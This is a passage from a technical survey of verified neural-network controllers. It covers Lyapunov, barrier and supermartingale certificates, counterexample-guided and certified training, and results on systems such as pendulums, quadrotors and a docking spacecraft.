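where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds a number v. If this holds wherever V(x) ≤ ρ, if x′ stays in the box, and if v/κ ≤ ρ, then no disturbance can drive the state out of the set V ≤ ρ. From any state in the set, V(x′) is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v, and since v ≤ κρ, that sum is at most ρ. Such a set is *robustly invariant*.

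Take the running example with k = 1, so that x′ = 0.2x + w, and let V = |x|. Then

|x′| ≤ 0.2|x| + |w|,

which gives κ = 0.8, v = 0.1 and v/κ = 0.125. V falls whenever |x| is greater than 0.125, whatever the disturbance does, because 0.2|x| + 0.1 is then less than |x|. From x = 1 under a steady disturbance of 0.1, the state takes the values 0.3, 0.16, 0.132 and 0.1264, and it approaches 0.125 without reaching it. The limit |x| ≤ 1 therefore holds forever, and every run approaches the band |x| ≤ 0.125.

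The band cannot be narrower, since a steady disturbance of 0.1 holds the state at exactly 0.125. No certificate can prove convergence to zero either. At x = 0, a disturbance of 0.1 leads to x′ = 0.1, so a Lyapunov function would have to satisfy V(0.1) ≤ (1 − κ)V(0) = 0, but V must be positive at 0.1. The same inequality proves convergence if the disturbance stops, because |x| then shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step.

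### Continuous time

A plant in continuous time has no next state, only a rate of change, ẋ = f(x, π(x)). By the chain rule, V changes along a run at the rate

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)),

where ∇V is the gradient, the list of slopes of V in each direction. Control theorists call this the *Lie derivative*. The verifier can compute it from the present state without solving the differential equation.

Li and colleagues check the condition ∇V · f ≤ −κV only on the shell where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. They also check that the motion never points out of the box where V ≤ c₂ on its edge. In the shell, V then falls at least as fast as e^(−κt). Every run from V ≤ c₂ therefore enters the inner set V ≤ c₁ within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ and stays there, because V is falling on the boundary of that set.

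The proof leaves out the inner set because the decrease condition is hard to verify near the target and may fail there. For ẋ = −x and V = x², V changes at the rate −2x². A verifier whose bounds are off by one millionth cannot confirm that this rate is negative once |x| is below about 0.0007. The minimum of a trained V may also lie slightly off the target, and V cannot decrease from its minimum. In discrete time, adding a term such as |x| can fix the minimum at the target, but |x| has no gradient at zero, and the continuous-time condition uses the gradient.

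Without a further assumption or proof about behaviour near the target, the proof shows that runs arrive near the target, but not that they converge to it. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) reports that some earlier methods assume that a neighbourhood of the target is stable, while others do not check it. Its own method aims for a target region instead of a point and assumes that the loop never leaves it. If the linear approximation of the closed loop at the target is stable, a quadratic Lyapunov function proves convergence in some neighbourhood, which completes the proof if that neighbourhood contains the whole inner set.

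For barrier functions in continuous time, Zhao and colleagues replace the third condition with

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

A run that starts with B ≤ 0 never reaches B > 0. If it did, there would be a last moment before then when B = 0. B would be falling at that moment, so it would be negative just afterwards and would have to cross zero again, which contradicts that moment being the last.

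The condition must require B's rate of change to be strictly negative wherever B = 0. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) states the rule with ≤ 0, which makes it false. For example, let ẋ = 1, let runs start at x ≤ −1, let x ≥ 1 be unsafe, and take B = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where its slope is also zero, so its rate of change there is 0 and the ≤ 0 condition holds. Yet the run from x = −1 reaches the unsafe state x = 1 after two time units. Training in the paper's tool pushes the rate below zero, but the formula given to the solver only rules out a positive rate.

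Li and colleagues' version also allows equality at the boundary but sets a condition inside the safe set. With the sign convention used here, it requires ∇B · f ≤ −αB wherever B ≤ 0, for some α > 0. The closer B is to zero, the more slowly it may rise, so a run that starts with B < 0 never reaches zero. The function x³ fails this condition just to the left of zero.

### When the check fails

Under all these rules, a valid certificate proves the specification, but an invalid one proves nothing about the controller. For example, every run of the closed loop x′ = 0.5x + 2y, y′ = 0.5y converges to zero, but the candidate V = |x| + |y| fails because it rises from 1 to 2.5 in the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5). The candidate V = |x| + 8|y| passes because its next value is at most 0.5|x| + 6|y|, which is at most three quarters of its current value.

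The counterexample (0, 1) therefore comes from a fault in V, so the learner should change only V. A counterexample to a barrier condition may likewise be a state that no run visits, as x = 1 was for the half-trained controller. Only a run that starts at a permitted state and breaks the specification shows that the controller is unsafe. A learner that may change both networks has no simple way to tell which one is at fault.

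### Random disturbances

If the disturbances have a known probability distribution, V needs to fall only on average. A *supermartingale* is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the present one, is never above the present one. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use one to prove that a loop reaches a goal set without first entering an unsafe set. For a number λ > 1, they require that

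- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere,
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state,
- V(x) ≥ λ at every unsafe state, and
- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ λ, for some fixed ε > 0.

E stands for the average over the random disturbance. The loop then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ from every starting state.

To see why, we can stop each run when it reaches the goal or when V reaches λ. Until then, V never rises on average, so its average at the end is at most 1. Runs that stop with V ≥ λ contribute at least λ times their probability to that average, so their probability is at most 1/λ. Each step also lowers V by at least ε on average, and V cannot fall below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε. Every run therefore stops with probability 1, and those that don't stop with V ≥ λ reach the goal. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with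 Formal Guarantees* (2023) improves the bound by multiplying 1/λ by a factor of at most 1.

The weak controller with k = 0.29 gives a numerical case. Let w be uniformly random between −0.1 and 0.1 and independent at every step. Runs start with |x| ≤ 0.5 and have to reach |x| ≤ 0.25 before |x| reaches 1. For V = 4x²,

E[V(x′)] = 0.828·V(x) + 0.013,

which is at least 0.029 below V(x) everywhere outside the goal. V is at most 1 at the start and at least 4 in the unsafe set, so the loop succeeds with probability at least 75%. The expected number of steps is at most about 34. The steeper function V = 16x⁴ also satisfies the conditions and raises the bound to 93.75%. Its sixth-power counterpart would give 98.4%, but its expected value rises near |x| = 0.25, so it is not a certificate. The true probability is almost 1, since a failure from x = 0.5 needs at least 19 steps with the disturbance close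 to its maximum.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

Under the worst-case reading, the same controller fails the same task, because a steady disturbance of 0.1 drives the state from 0.5 past 1 and the state never reaches the goal. In a worst-case proof, every sublevel set of the certificate that satisfies the conditions is invariant, whereas a supermartingale only makes it unlikely that a run climbs to a much higher level. This is also why Žikelić and colleagues cannot prove a probability of exactly 1 when there is an unsafe set, since λ would have to be infinite.

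The probabilistic proof depends on the distribution of the disturbances as well as their range. If real gusts last for twenty steps, the disturbances are not independent and the 93.75% figure no longer follows. A worst-case proof for the controller with k = 1 still holds if no gust exceeds 0.1.

The 93.75% bound covers unlimited time only in the sense that the run has no deadline for reaching the goal, and the task ends once it does. No certificate can prove a positive probability that the weak controller stays within |x| ≤ 1 forever, because the true probability is zero.

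Another kind of guarantee comes from checking the certificate only at sampled states. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, offer it for systems with too many dimensions to divide into cells. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except on a small set of states. The uncertainty here concerns the proof itself, and the exceptional set could include states that matter.

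### Bounding an average over a cell of states

The expected decrease in V must hold at infinitely many states, and when V is a neural network, the average E[V(x′)] has no simple formula. Random sampling estimates this average well but, as Lechner and colleagues point out, gives only a statistical bound. Žikelić and colleagues instead cover the state space with a grid and compute a guaranteed bound.

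At each grid point, the verifier divides the range of the disturbance into intervals and uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on V(x′) for each one. Weighting each bound by the probability of its interval and adding the results gives an upper bound on the average of V(x′). In the example with V = 4x², V is 1 at x = 0.5 and the true average of the next value is 0.841. Two intervals give a bound of 1.030, which is too loose to show a decrease, but four give 0.934, which is tight enough. This method requires the disturbance to have a bounded range or independent components.

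The second step extends the result from the grid point to its surroundings. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, the verifier requires a decrease of more than τK at each point, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast V, the plant and the controller can change. Shifting the state by τ changes the action by at most L_π·τ and the next state by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. V therefore changes by at most L_V·τ at the current state and L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ at the next state, and these two bounds add up to τK.

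In the example, K is about 20 and the four intervals leave a decrease of 0.066, so every state has to lie within about 0.003 of a grid point, and neighbouring grid points can be about 0.006 apart. This grid is finer than necessary because the formula allows the next state to move 1.55 times as far as the present one, while the true factor is 0.91. The formula overestimates the factor because Lipschitz constants don't account for the controller counteracting the plant. Even so, Žikelić and colleagues verified probabilities of 90% to 93% on three small control tasks.

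In continuous time, the average rate of change of V also depends on its second derivatives, because noise raises the average value of a curved function even when the state has no drift. The 0.013 in the example above comes from the same effect. Kong, Escobar and colleagues bound this average rate over each cell, which requires a smooth V and so excludes ordinary ReLU networks.

### When a certificate must exist

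If a controller is safe, the set of all states its runs can reach is invariant and contains no unsafe state. In discrete time, the function that is −1 on this set and 1 elsewhere is therefore a valid barrier function. It has little practical use, because a verifier can't evaluate it without the complete reachable set.

A safe system may have no differentiable barrier function that meets the strict condition. Suppose the state never moves, so that ẋ = 0, with starts at x ≤ 0 and unsafe states at x ≥ 1. This system is safe, but any differentiable B must cross zero somewhere between 0 and 1. B does not change over time at that point, because the state never moves, so the strict condition fails. Even the slightest constant drift toward x = 1 would make this system unsafe. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, proves that a barrier function exists if the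 system stays safe when its rate of change is off by some small ε, the set of safe states is bounded, and the starting and unsafe sets do not touch.

His construction starts from the set of states that the system can reach with errors of size ε. An undisturbed run can cross the boundary of this set at most once, and only inwards. The time since the crossing (negative before it) rises steadily along each run. The barrier function is a smoothed version of this time with the sign reversed.

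*Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) covers the case in which the permitted set is itself invariant. Any differentiable function that describes the set is then a certificate of a somewhat more general type, provided its gradient is nonzero on the boundary. The function x³ does not meet this condition because its gradient is zero at the boundary point x = 0.

Stable systems have Lyapunov functions under mild conditions, and *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) derives a theorem about barriers for robustly safe systems from that fact. But a Lyapunov function of a chosen shape need not exist. Stable linear systems always have a quadratic one. The system

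ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y

is only slightly more complicated, and all its runs converge to zero, as V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) recalls that it has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, and adds that no ratio of polynomials works either. The difficulty is that x can grow enormously before it shrinks. From the state (1, 10) it climbs to about 810 while y falls to 1. For larger starting values of y, the peak grows exponentially, and a polynomial cannot be lower at the peak than at the start.

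A controller usually has to work only in a bounded region, which limits this kind of growth. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a proof that a polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded, closed sets if it converges exponentially fast near the target. Without exponential convergence, a system may have no polynomial Lyapunov function even close to the target. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives an example of degree seven, and *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives one of degree three.

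On a bounded region, a large enough neural network with smooth units can approximate any smooth certificate and its gradient as closely as desired. So if some smooth certificate satisfies the conditions with a margin, a network can too. However, this gives no useful limit on how large the network must be, and training may still fail to find such a network.

For random disturbances, most known rules are sufficient but not necessary. For pure safety, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x is a certificate with an exact bound, but computing it is the original problem. Requiring V to decrease by a fixed ε in expectation at each step is more restrictive. A random walk that steps left or right with equal probability reaches zero with probability 1, but the expected time is infinite. The rule implies an expected time of at most V/ε, so no function V can satisfy it for this walk.

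Similar gaps exist for long-run specifications, such as visiting a charging station again and again. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) describes its rule for them as incomplete. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) proves that suitable certificates exist for a broad class of these specifications. These certificates give the exact probability that the specification holds when there are finitely many states, and in general come arbitrarily close to it. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives sound and complete rules for *reactivity* specifications, which require, for instance, that a system keeps granting requests as long as requests keep arriving.

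## Learning a controller and its certificate together

No certificate exists for a controller that violates its specification, so a search over V alone is wasted if the controller is bad. A joint search can use each violated condition to change both. Take a plant with two state variables,

x′ = 0.5x + 2y, y′ = 1.2y + u,

the controller u = −ky and the candidate certificate V = |x| + c|y|. In the worst case, one step turns V into 0.5|x| + (2 + c·|1.2 − k|)·|y|, so V decreases from every state except zero exactly when

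2 + c·|1.2 − k| < c.

With k = 0.1, no value of c works, because |1.2 − k| is greater than 1. With k = 0.7, every c above 4 works. Suppose the search has reached k = 0.1 and c = 1, and the state (0, 1) is on the list of counterexamples. A small gradient step then raises k and slightly lowers c. Once k passes 0.2, further steps raise c as well.

The condition contains the product of c and k. Chang, Roohi and Gao explain in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) that such products prevented earlier methods with polynomial certificates from learning an explicit controller and its Lyapunov function together. Gradient descent can handle these products, although it may not find a solution.

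### One pass through the loop

Most later methods follow the pattern of Chang and colleagues, with variations. The full loop has six steps.

1. Start from a simple controller. Chang and colleagues use a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), which is the best linear controller for a linear approximation of the plant near the target. The weights of V can be random. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, start from a controller trained by reinforcement learning.
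2. Train both networks on a set of sampled states. The loss of Chang and colleagues is the average of max(0, −V) + max(0, V̇) over the samples, plus V(0)², where V̇ is the rate at which V changes along a run. It is zero if no sample violates a condition.
3. Attack the result with a gradient-based falsifier, add the states found to the training set and train again.
4. When the attacks find nothing more, call the verifier.
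5. If the verifier returns a counterexample, add it to the training set together with points sampled near it, and go back to step 2. Mandal and colleagues add the nearby points so that the networks change over a whole neighbourhood and do not just fit one state.
6. Stop when the verifier returns a proof.

Both Chang and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues call the verifier in every round and use no separate attack. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, instead train against attacks alone and run the verifier only after training.

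Only the verifier's proof is sound. The LQR controller ignores the plant's nonlinear terms, the loss covers only finitely many states, and an attack can miss a violation. These errors cannot cause the verifier to accept a false result, because it checks the final weights at every state in the region. dReal can return a spurious counterexample because of its tolerance. This only adds a training sample, but it can waste time, and Kong, Escobar and colleagues list the extra training rounds as a drawback of such solvers.

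The guarantee then depends on the condition used in that final check, and errors have occurred there. For their two hardest systems, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those results do not quite prove the original conditions. Yang and colleagues found that the code for a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues skipped parts of the region for an aircraft model with six state variables. The corrected code failed on that model.

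Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, raise a more basic objection to the work of Chang and colleagues. The learned controller may not apply the action that holds the plant at the target, in which case the target is not a resting point. The check can miss this because it leaves out a small ball around the target. For example, a controller with a small constant error might make the next state x′ = 0.2x + 0.05. V = |x| decreases wherever |x| > 0.0625, so a check that leaves out |x| < 0.1 succeeds, but every run settles at 0.0625 instead of zero. Yang and colleagues prevent this by construction. Their controller outputs φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, clipped to the motor's limits, where φ is the network, x* the target and u* the action needed there, so the output at x* is u* whatever the network's weights.

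### Which states have to satisfy the condition

Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box and then looked for the largest sublevel set that fits inside it. If the box contains a state from which the loop cannot converge, training can never succeed. Yang and colleagues require the decrease only where V < ρ, which is the condition from the previous section, and turn it into the loss

max(0, min( max(0, F(x)) + c₀·H(x′), ρ − V(x) )).

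Here F(x) = V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x) is positive if V falls too slowly, H(x′) measures how far the next state lies outside the box, and c₀ sets the balance between them. The loss is zero if V(x) ≥ ρ, or if V falls fast enough and x′ stays in the box. For example, the weak motor from the previous section can push by at most 0.1, so the state x = 0.45 leads to 0.44. With V = |x| and κ = 0.05, this gives F = 0.0125. The state adds nothing to the loss if ρ = 0.4, but adds 0.0125 if ρ = 0.5.

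The new condition also allows a larger region, because the sublevel set may extend past the box, and the part inside the box is certified. Yang and colleagues give the example x′ = x + 0.1u in the plane, with u = −x, V = |x|² and a square box. The older methods certify only the circle that touches the sides of the square, while the new condition certifies the whole square, which is 27% larger. In six dimensions, a box has more than 12 times the volume of the ball inside it.

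A learner can satisfy the decrease condition too easily by shrinking the region, since a tiny set around the target contains few states that could violate the condition. Yang and colleagues therefore choose states that the region should cover and add a penalty of max(0, V(xᵢ)/ρ − 1) for each. They also begin with a small box and enlarge it during training. Finally, they penalize large weights to keep the networks' outputs from changing too steeply, which makes the verifier's bounds tighter.

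### From the pendulum to a docking spacecraft

Chang and colleagues tested their method on four systems. The certificates were small networks with smooth units, and the controllers were almost always linear, with only a handful of learned numbers. For an inverted pendulum, dReal proved the conditions for all states within a distance of 6 from the upright position, except for a disc of radius 0.2 around the target. Training took 25.5 and the solver 0.6, probably in seconds, though the published table gives no unit. A sum-of-squares method, which searches for polynomial certificates, found a region of attraction only 1.75 by 1.2 across. The other systems were a vehicle following a path, a two-link balancing robot and a ducted fan in hover, which has six state variables. The robot and the fan are the two systems with relaxed conditions. Across the four systems, Chang and colleagues report regions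 of attraction 300% to 600% larger than with LQR.

Fossil 2.0, a tool that Edwards, Peruffo and Abate released in 2023, implements loops of this kind for several types of specification, including safety, stability and reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Mandal and colleagues object that such methods have to verify every certificate condition over the whole relevant state space, which comes to require too much computation. Their certificate definition and verifier differ slightly from Fossil's, so instead of running Fossil, they implemented its type of certificate in their own loop and compared that with two improvements.

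Their test case is a 12 kg spacecraft that has to dock with another in two dimensions. Its state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, each thruster gives at most one newton, and the permitted speed falls as the craft gets closer. Before any verification, they trained controllers of several sizes by reinforcement learning and simulated each one 4,000 times. Networks with at least eight units per layer docked in 99% to 100% of runs, but the share of safe runs varied erratically, from 30% with two layers of 16 units to 5% with two layers of 32 and 100% with two layers of 64. Docking took 50 steps or more on average, which is too many for a verifier to unroll.

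The joint loop used a controller with two hidden layers of 20 units and a certificate with two hidden layers of 30. These were the smallest sizes for which the loop finished in reasonable time. The orbital equations are linear and all units are ReLUs, so the verifier Marabou could handle the plant and both networks together.

The first improvement is a filter, program code outside the network that sets V to −10 in the goal region and to 1.2 in the unsafe region. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, which leaves less to train and verify. Mandal and colleagues let the craft start anywhere in a square around the target and gave each run 12 hours. Without the filter, one run in 25 succeeded, and only for the smallest square. With the filter, all five runs succeeded for starts up to 2 metres away in each direction, after 1.9 hours on average. For starts up to 3 metres away,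 two of five succeeded, and for 4 metres, none did.

The second improvement is to chain certificates. The first controller and certificate cover a small region around the goal. The next controller only has to reach that region, where the first one takes over, and each further pair extends the region outwards. Together the certificates prove that the whole chain works, because each one guarantees that its controller reaches the next region inwards in finitely many steps and avoids unsafe states on the way. Five pairs cover starting points up to 11 metres away, and all five attempts at the last pair succeeded. The reported 5.7 hours count only the fastest of five attempts at each stage, so the total computation time was several times longer.

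Mandal and colleagues also use a stricter condition in training than in verification. Training aims for V to fall by 0.0001 per step, while the verifier checks only for a fall of 0.0000001. This margin helps the loop finish, but the proof gives almost no information about how long docking takes. At the verified rate, V could take ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0. The certificate proves that the craft docks eventually, although similar controllers needed only about 50 steps in simulations.

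### Controllers that cannot see the whole state

Many real controllers receive only sensor readings and have to estimate the rest of the state. Yang and colleagues train a third network for this, an *observer*, which corrects a running estimate whenever the readings differ from what the estimate predicts. The certificate depends on both the true state and the estimation error, so the verifier has twice as many inputs as the plant has state variables.

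One test used a pendulum whose controller observes only the angle. The motor's torque was limited to a third of the greatest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum, whereas earlier pendulum tests allowed more than eight times that torque. α,β-CROWN completed the proof in 94 seconds. The harder test used a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which had to hold a constant height using six lidar distance readings with a range of 5 metres. Including the estimation errors, this problem has eight dimensions, and verification took 8.9 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for a quadrotor with a fully observed state of six variables. The model has no sensor noise or wind, and the only uncertainty is in the starting state and its first estimate.

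These experiments also support leaving the verifier out of training. With the older condition applied to the whole box, attacks on the quadrotor kept finding violations no matter how long training continued. With the new condition, the attacks soon found no violations, and the verifier then completed the proof.

### Starting from an estimate of the true region

Yang and colleagues still needed a good starting controller. Li and colleagues argue that counterexamples can usually only refine a controller and certificate that already almost work, and that from a poor start, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Their method adds an earlier stage based on Zubov's theorem, which describes the exact region of attraction with a single function W.

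To compute W at a state, follow the run from there forever and add up its squared distance from the target over time. The total is typically finite if the run converges and infinite if it does not. Then W = tanh(a × total), for some a > 0, is less than 1 inside the region of attraction and equal to 1 outside. For the system ẋ = −x + x³ with a = 1, the total is −½·ln(1 − x²), and

W = x²/(2 − x²).

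W rises from 0 at the target to 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, the ends of the region of attraction. Inside the region, W decreases along every run at the rate a(1 − W²)·|x|², so it is also a Lyapunov function.

Li and colleagues train V to behave like W. Following each run to its end would be slow, so they simulate only a short stretch, sometimes just 0.01 seconds, and use the network's value at the end to account for the rest. They also use the current V to choose where to sample, taking one batch of states from inside the estimated region and another from places where V is close to 1. Random sampling would mostly miss the region, which for a pole balanced on a moving cart fills less than 1% of the training box. From time to time, they simulate runs from inside the estimated region and enlarge the box to contain every state on the runs that converge.

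The counterexample loop follows as a second stage. Li and colleagues tested the two stages separately and together on the cart and pole and on the planar quadrotor. With only the first stage, simulated runs converged for every trained controller, but attacks always found states where V failed to decrease. With only the counterexample loop, even the simulations failed every time. Controllers trained with both stages passed every attack test on both systems, and α,β-CROWN proved the result in all five runs on the cart and pole. These results confirm that the loop depends on its starting point, but Li and colleagues did not test it with the LQR starting controllers that earlier methods use. In the same comparison, the method of Yang and colleagues succeeded on the quadrotor in all five runs with its own starting controllers.

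The two-stage method produced much larger regions. For the cart and pole, its average volume was 330 times that of the next best method, or about four times the width in each of four directions. For the quadrotor, the reported factor is 150,000, or about seven times the width in each of six directions, but the evidence there is attack tests, not a proof. Volumes matter because a method can have a high success rate and still produce nearly useless regions. On the cart and pole, the method of Wu and colleagues also succeeded in every run, but its average volume was 0.021, compared with 306 for the two-stage method.

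### How dimensions and times have moved

The table lists the results by year of publication. The times for the spacecraft include training, and the others cover verification only.

| Source and system | State variables | Verifier | Time | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, pendulum | 2 | dReal | 0.6 s | decrease of V outside a small disc |
| Chang and colleagues, two-link robot | 4 | dReal | 458 s | slightly relaxed conditions |
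| Chang and colleagues, ducted fan | 6 | dReal | 51 s | slightly relaxed conditions |
| Mandal and colleagues, spacecraft | 4 | Marabou | 5.7 h | safe docking from up to 11 m, five controllers |
| Yang and colleagues, planar quadrotor | 6 | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 h | region of attraction, discrete time |
| Yang and colleagues, quadrotor with lidar | 8, with estimation errors | α,β-CROWN | 8.9 h | region of attraction, discrete time |
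| Li and colleagues, cart and pole | 4 | α,β-CROWN | 21 h | arrival in a small set around the target, continuous time |
| Li and colleagues, planar quadrotor | 6 | α,β-CROWN | 58 h | runs never leave a set, continuous time |
| Li and colleagues, full quadrotor | 12 | none | – | simulated runs only |

Within about five years, proofs of the unrelaxed conditions advanced from two-dimensional systems to eight-dimensional ones, but only in discrete time. Continuous time is harder because the condition multiplies the gradient of V by the plant's rate of change, and linear bounds on products are loose. For the planar quadrotor in continuous time, Li and colleagues proved only that V decreases in a thin shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. No run can leave through this shell, so the set inside it is invariant, but the proof does not show that runs converge.

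On small systems, the choice of verifier matters more than any other factor in the table. For one oscillator with two state variables, dReal took almost 11 hours to complete a proof that α,β-CROWN completed in 4 seconds. On the other systems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN was about 30 to 430 times faster. On the cart and pole, dReal returned no answer.

Part of the time goes into finding how large a region the verifier can prove. Yang and colleagues use bisection on ρ, which requires a new verification run for each trial value. Li and colleagues instead adjust the levels of V during a single run. When the verifier finds a counterexample near the edge of the shell, it narrows the shell to exclude that counterexample. The boxes it has already proved remain valid, because narrowing the shell only removes states where the condition must hold.

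### Training on the verifier's own bound

Counterexample training can produce networks that satisfy the conditions but are hard to verify. In the running example x′ = (1.2 − k)x + w, the controller with k = 0.31 passes every test, but interval arithmetic needs boxes no wider than 0.032 to prove that it satisfies the conditions. *Certified training* avoids this by including the verifier in the loss. It divides the region into boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on the worst violation in each box, and adjusts the weights to reduce these bounds. Gradient descent can do this because the bounds are computed from the weights with ordinary matrix operations.

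The running example shows both the effect and the main difficulty. Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic and bounds the plant's term 1.2x and the controller's term −kx separately. On the single box from −1 to 1, its bound on |x′| is 1.3 + k for k ≥ 0. Training would reduce this by lowering k to zero, which switches the controller off and makes the loop unsafe. Now cut the range into four boxes of width 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the bounds become

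0.5 − k ≤ x′ ≤ 1.3 − 0.5k.

These bounds and those for the other boxes lie within the limit of 1 for k between 0.6 and 1.5. Training that starts at k = 0 now raises k to 0.6, where the loss reaches zero. The safe values of k run from 0.3 to 2.1, so this training rejects some safe controllers, but four boxes are enough to prove that every controller it accepts is safe.

In practice, the method therefore also splits boxes during training, as Li and colleagues describe in their 2026 tutorial on α,β-CROWN. When training cannot bring the bound on a box's violation below zero, the method splits the box in two. It can also keep the usual counterexamples in the loss as a safeguard. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that certified training gives a model that is five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

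Certified training takes more work, because it has to bound every box at each pass, and the number of boxes grows quickly with the dimension. It may also be less reliable. The 2025 study by Li and colleagues included both the certified training method that Shi, Hsieh and Zhang published in 2024 and the counterexample method of Yang and colleagues. On the seven systems where both methods ran, certified training succeeded in 25 of 35 runs and the counterexample method in 30. Certified training succeeded in only one of five runs on the cart and pole. Its certified regions were larger on five of the seven systems and smaller on the two vehicle tasks. Five runs per system are few, and Li and colleagues developed a competing method, although Zhang co-wrote all three papers.

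Researchers who use counterexamples can partly answer both complaints. To depend less on a good start, they can use an LQR controller, a box that grows during training or the Zubov stage. To make verification easier, they can penalise large weights, as Yang and colleagues do, or keep the networks very small, as Mandal and colleagues do. None of these measures optimises the verifier's bound directly. However, the two approaches are easy to combine because both use gradient descent on the same weights.

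### Random disturbances, learned plants and contraction

Kong, Escobar and colleagues extend certified training to continuous-time systems with random noise, where the certificate is a supermartingale. The loss adds up the bound violations over all cells of a partition, so a loss of zero proves that every condition holds in every cell, without separate verification. The same gradient adjusts both the controller and the certificate. This matters because a controller trained only for reward may not reach the required probability of success, in which case no certificate could prove it.

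The main difficulty is the number of cells. To limit this number, the program periodically splits only the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells elsewhere. This reportedly works for systems with up to five state variables. If a given network satisfies the conditions strictly, its loss provably tends to zero as the cells shrink. The bounds therefore cannot fail permanently for such a network, but training may not find one.

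For higher-dimensional systems, they train a certificate for a fixed controller from sampled states. They freeze all layers except the last, so that V is a weighted sum of fixed functions and each condition at each sampled state is a linear inequality in the weights. A linear program can then handle very many samples. The method scales to at least ten state variables, but it gives only the weaker guarantee described earlier, which allows a small set of exceptions.

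The plant can also be learned. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a neural network fitted to data can replace the equations for x′, and α,β-CROWN treats this network like any other part of the computation graph. A proof then applies only to the fitted network, as with the quadrotor benchmark in the competition.

Some tasks have no fixed target, and the natural requirement is that all runs approach one another. This property is called *contraction*. With k = 1 in the running example, two runs under the same disturbances move closer by a factor of five at every step, even if the disturbances keep both of them away from zero. For most systems, the ordinary distance between two runs can grow for a while before it shrinks, so the learner looks for a *contraction metric*, a matrix M(x) that measures distance differently at each state. Writing g for one step of the closed loop, the tutorial's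 condition is

(g(y) − g(x))ᵀ M(g(x)) (g(y) − g(x)) ≤ r²·(y − x)ᵀ M(x) (y − x)

for some r < 1 and all pairs of states x and y that are close together. The older form of this condition uses derivatives of the closed loop, which a ReLU network does not have everywhere. The new form needs only continuity. Its drawback is that the verifier has to cover pairs of states, so a plant with six state variables becomes a problem with twelve inputs. Both sides of the inequality also vanish when x = y. The numerical difficulty that a Lyapunov condition has near one target therefore occurs near every state.

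### Why a search ends without a proof

A search that runs out of time may have failed for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

The learner has failed if it cannot remove known counterexamples. This happened with the full quadrotor, which has 12 state variables. After long training, stronger attacks still found states where the certificate V did not decrease, although more than a million simulated runs from the estimated region all converged. Those runs suggest that the controller was good and the problem was in the certificate. A better starting point, a larger certificate network or a different training schedule might help, whereas a faster verifier would only find more counterexamples.

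If strong attacks find no violation and the verifier still cannot complete the proof, the problem is probably the verifier. This is probably the case for the continuous-time problems with six state variables. More computing time, tighter bounds or certified training may then be enough to complete the proof. However, an attack that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no violation exists, and a rare one may be preventing the proof.

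Finally, the task may have no solution. Suppose the weak motor, with its limit of 0.1, has to bring every state with |x| ≤ 0.6 to zero. From any x above 0.5, the next state is at least 1.2x − 0.1, which is greater than x, so no controller can succeed. A joint loop would never report this, and would keep producing counterexamples near 0.6 until the time ran out, as if the learner had failed. Proving that the task is impossible requires a separate argument, like the one above.

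Sometimes the control task can be solved, but no controller and certificate satisfy the formula. This was probably true of the old condition for the quadrotor, which required V to decrease throughout a box that may have contained states from which the loop could not converge. More training had not solved the problem, but changing the condition did.

When a run fails, a success elsewhere can also show that a solution exists. For the spacecraft with starts up to 3 metres away, two of five runs with the same network sizes succeeded, so the other three must have failed because of the learner or the verifier. With starts up to 4 metres away, all five runs with a single certificate failed, but chained certificates later solved the task. This shows that the spacecraft can dock safely from that distance, but not whether a single certificate could prove it for one controller with two layers of 20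 units.

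## Reachable sets and the refinement of abstract models

A verifier can do without a certificate if it follows all possible runs of the closed loop at once. The *reachable set* contains every state that the closed loop can be in after a given time, and the loop is safe for as long as this set contains no unsafe state. *Reachability analysis* computes such sets step by step. With a neural network in the loop, the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the verifier replaces it with an enclosure, a simpler set that contains it. R₀ contains all starting states, and

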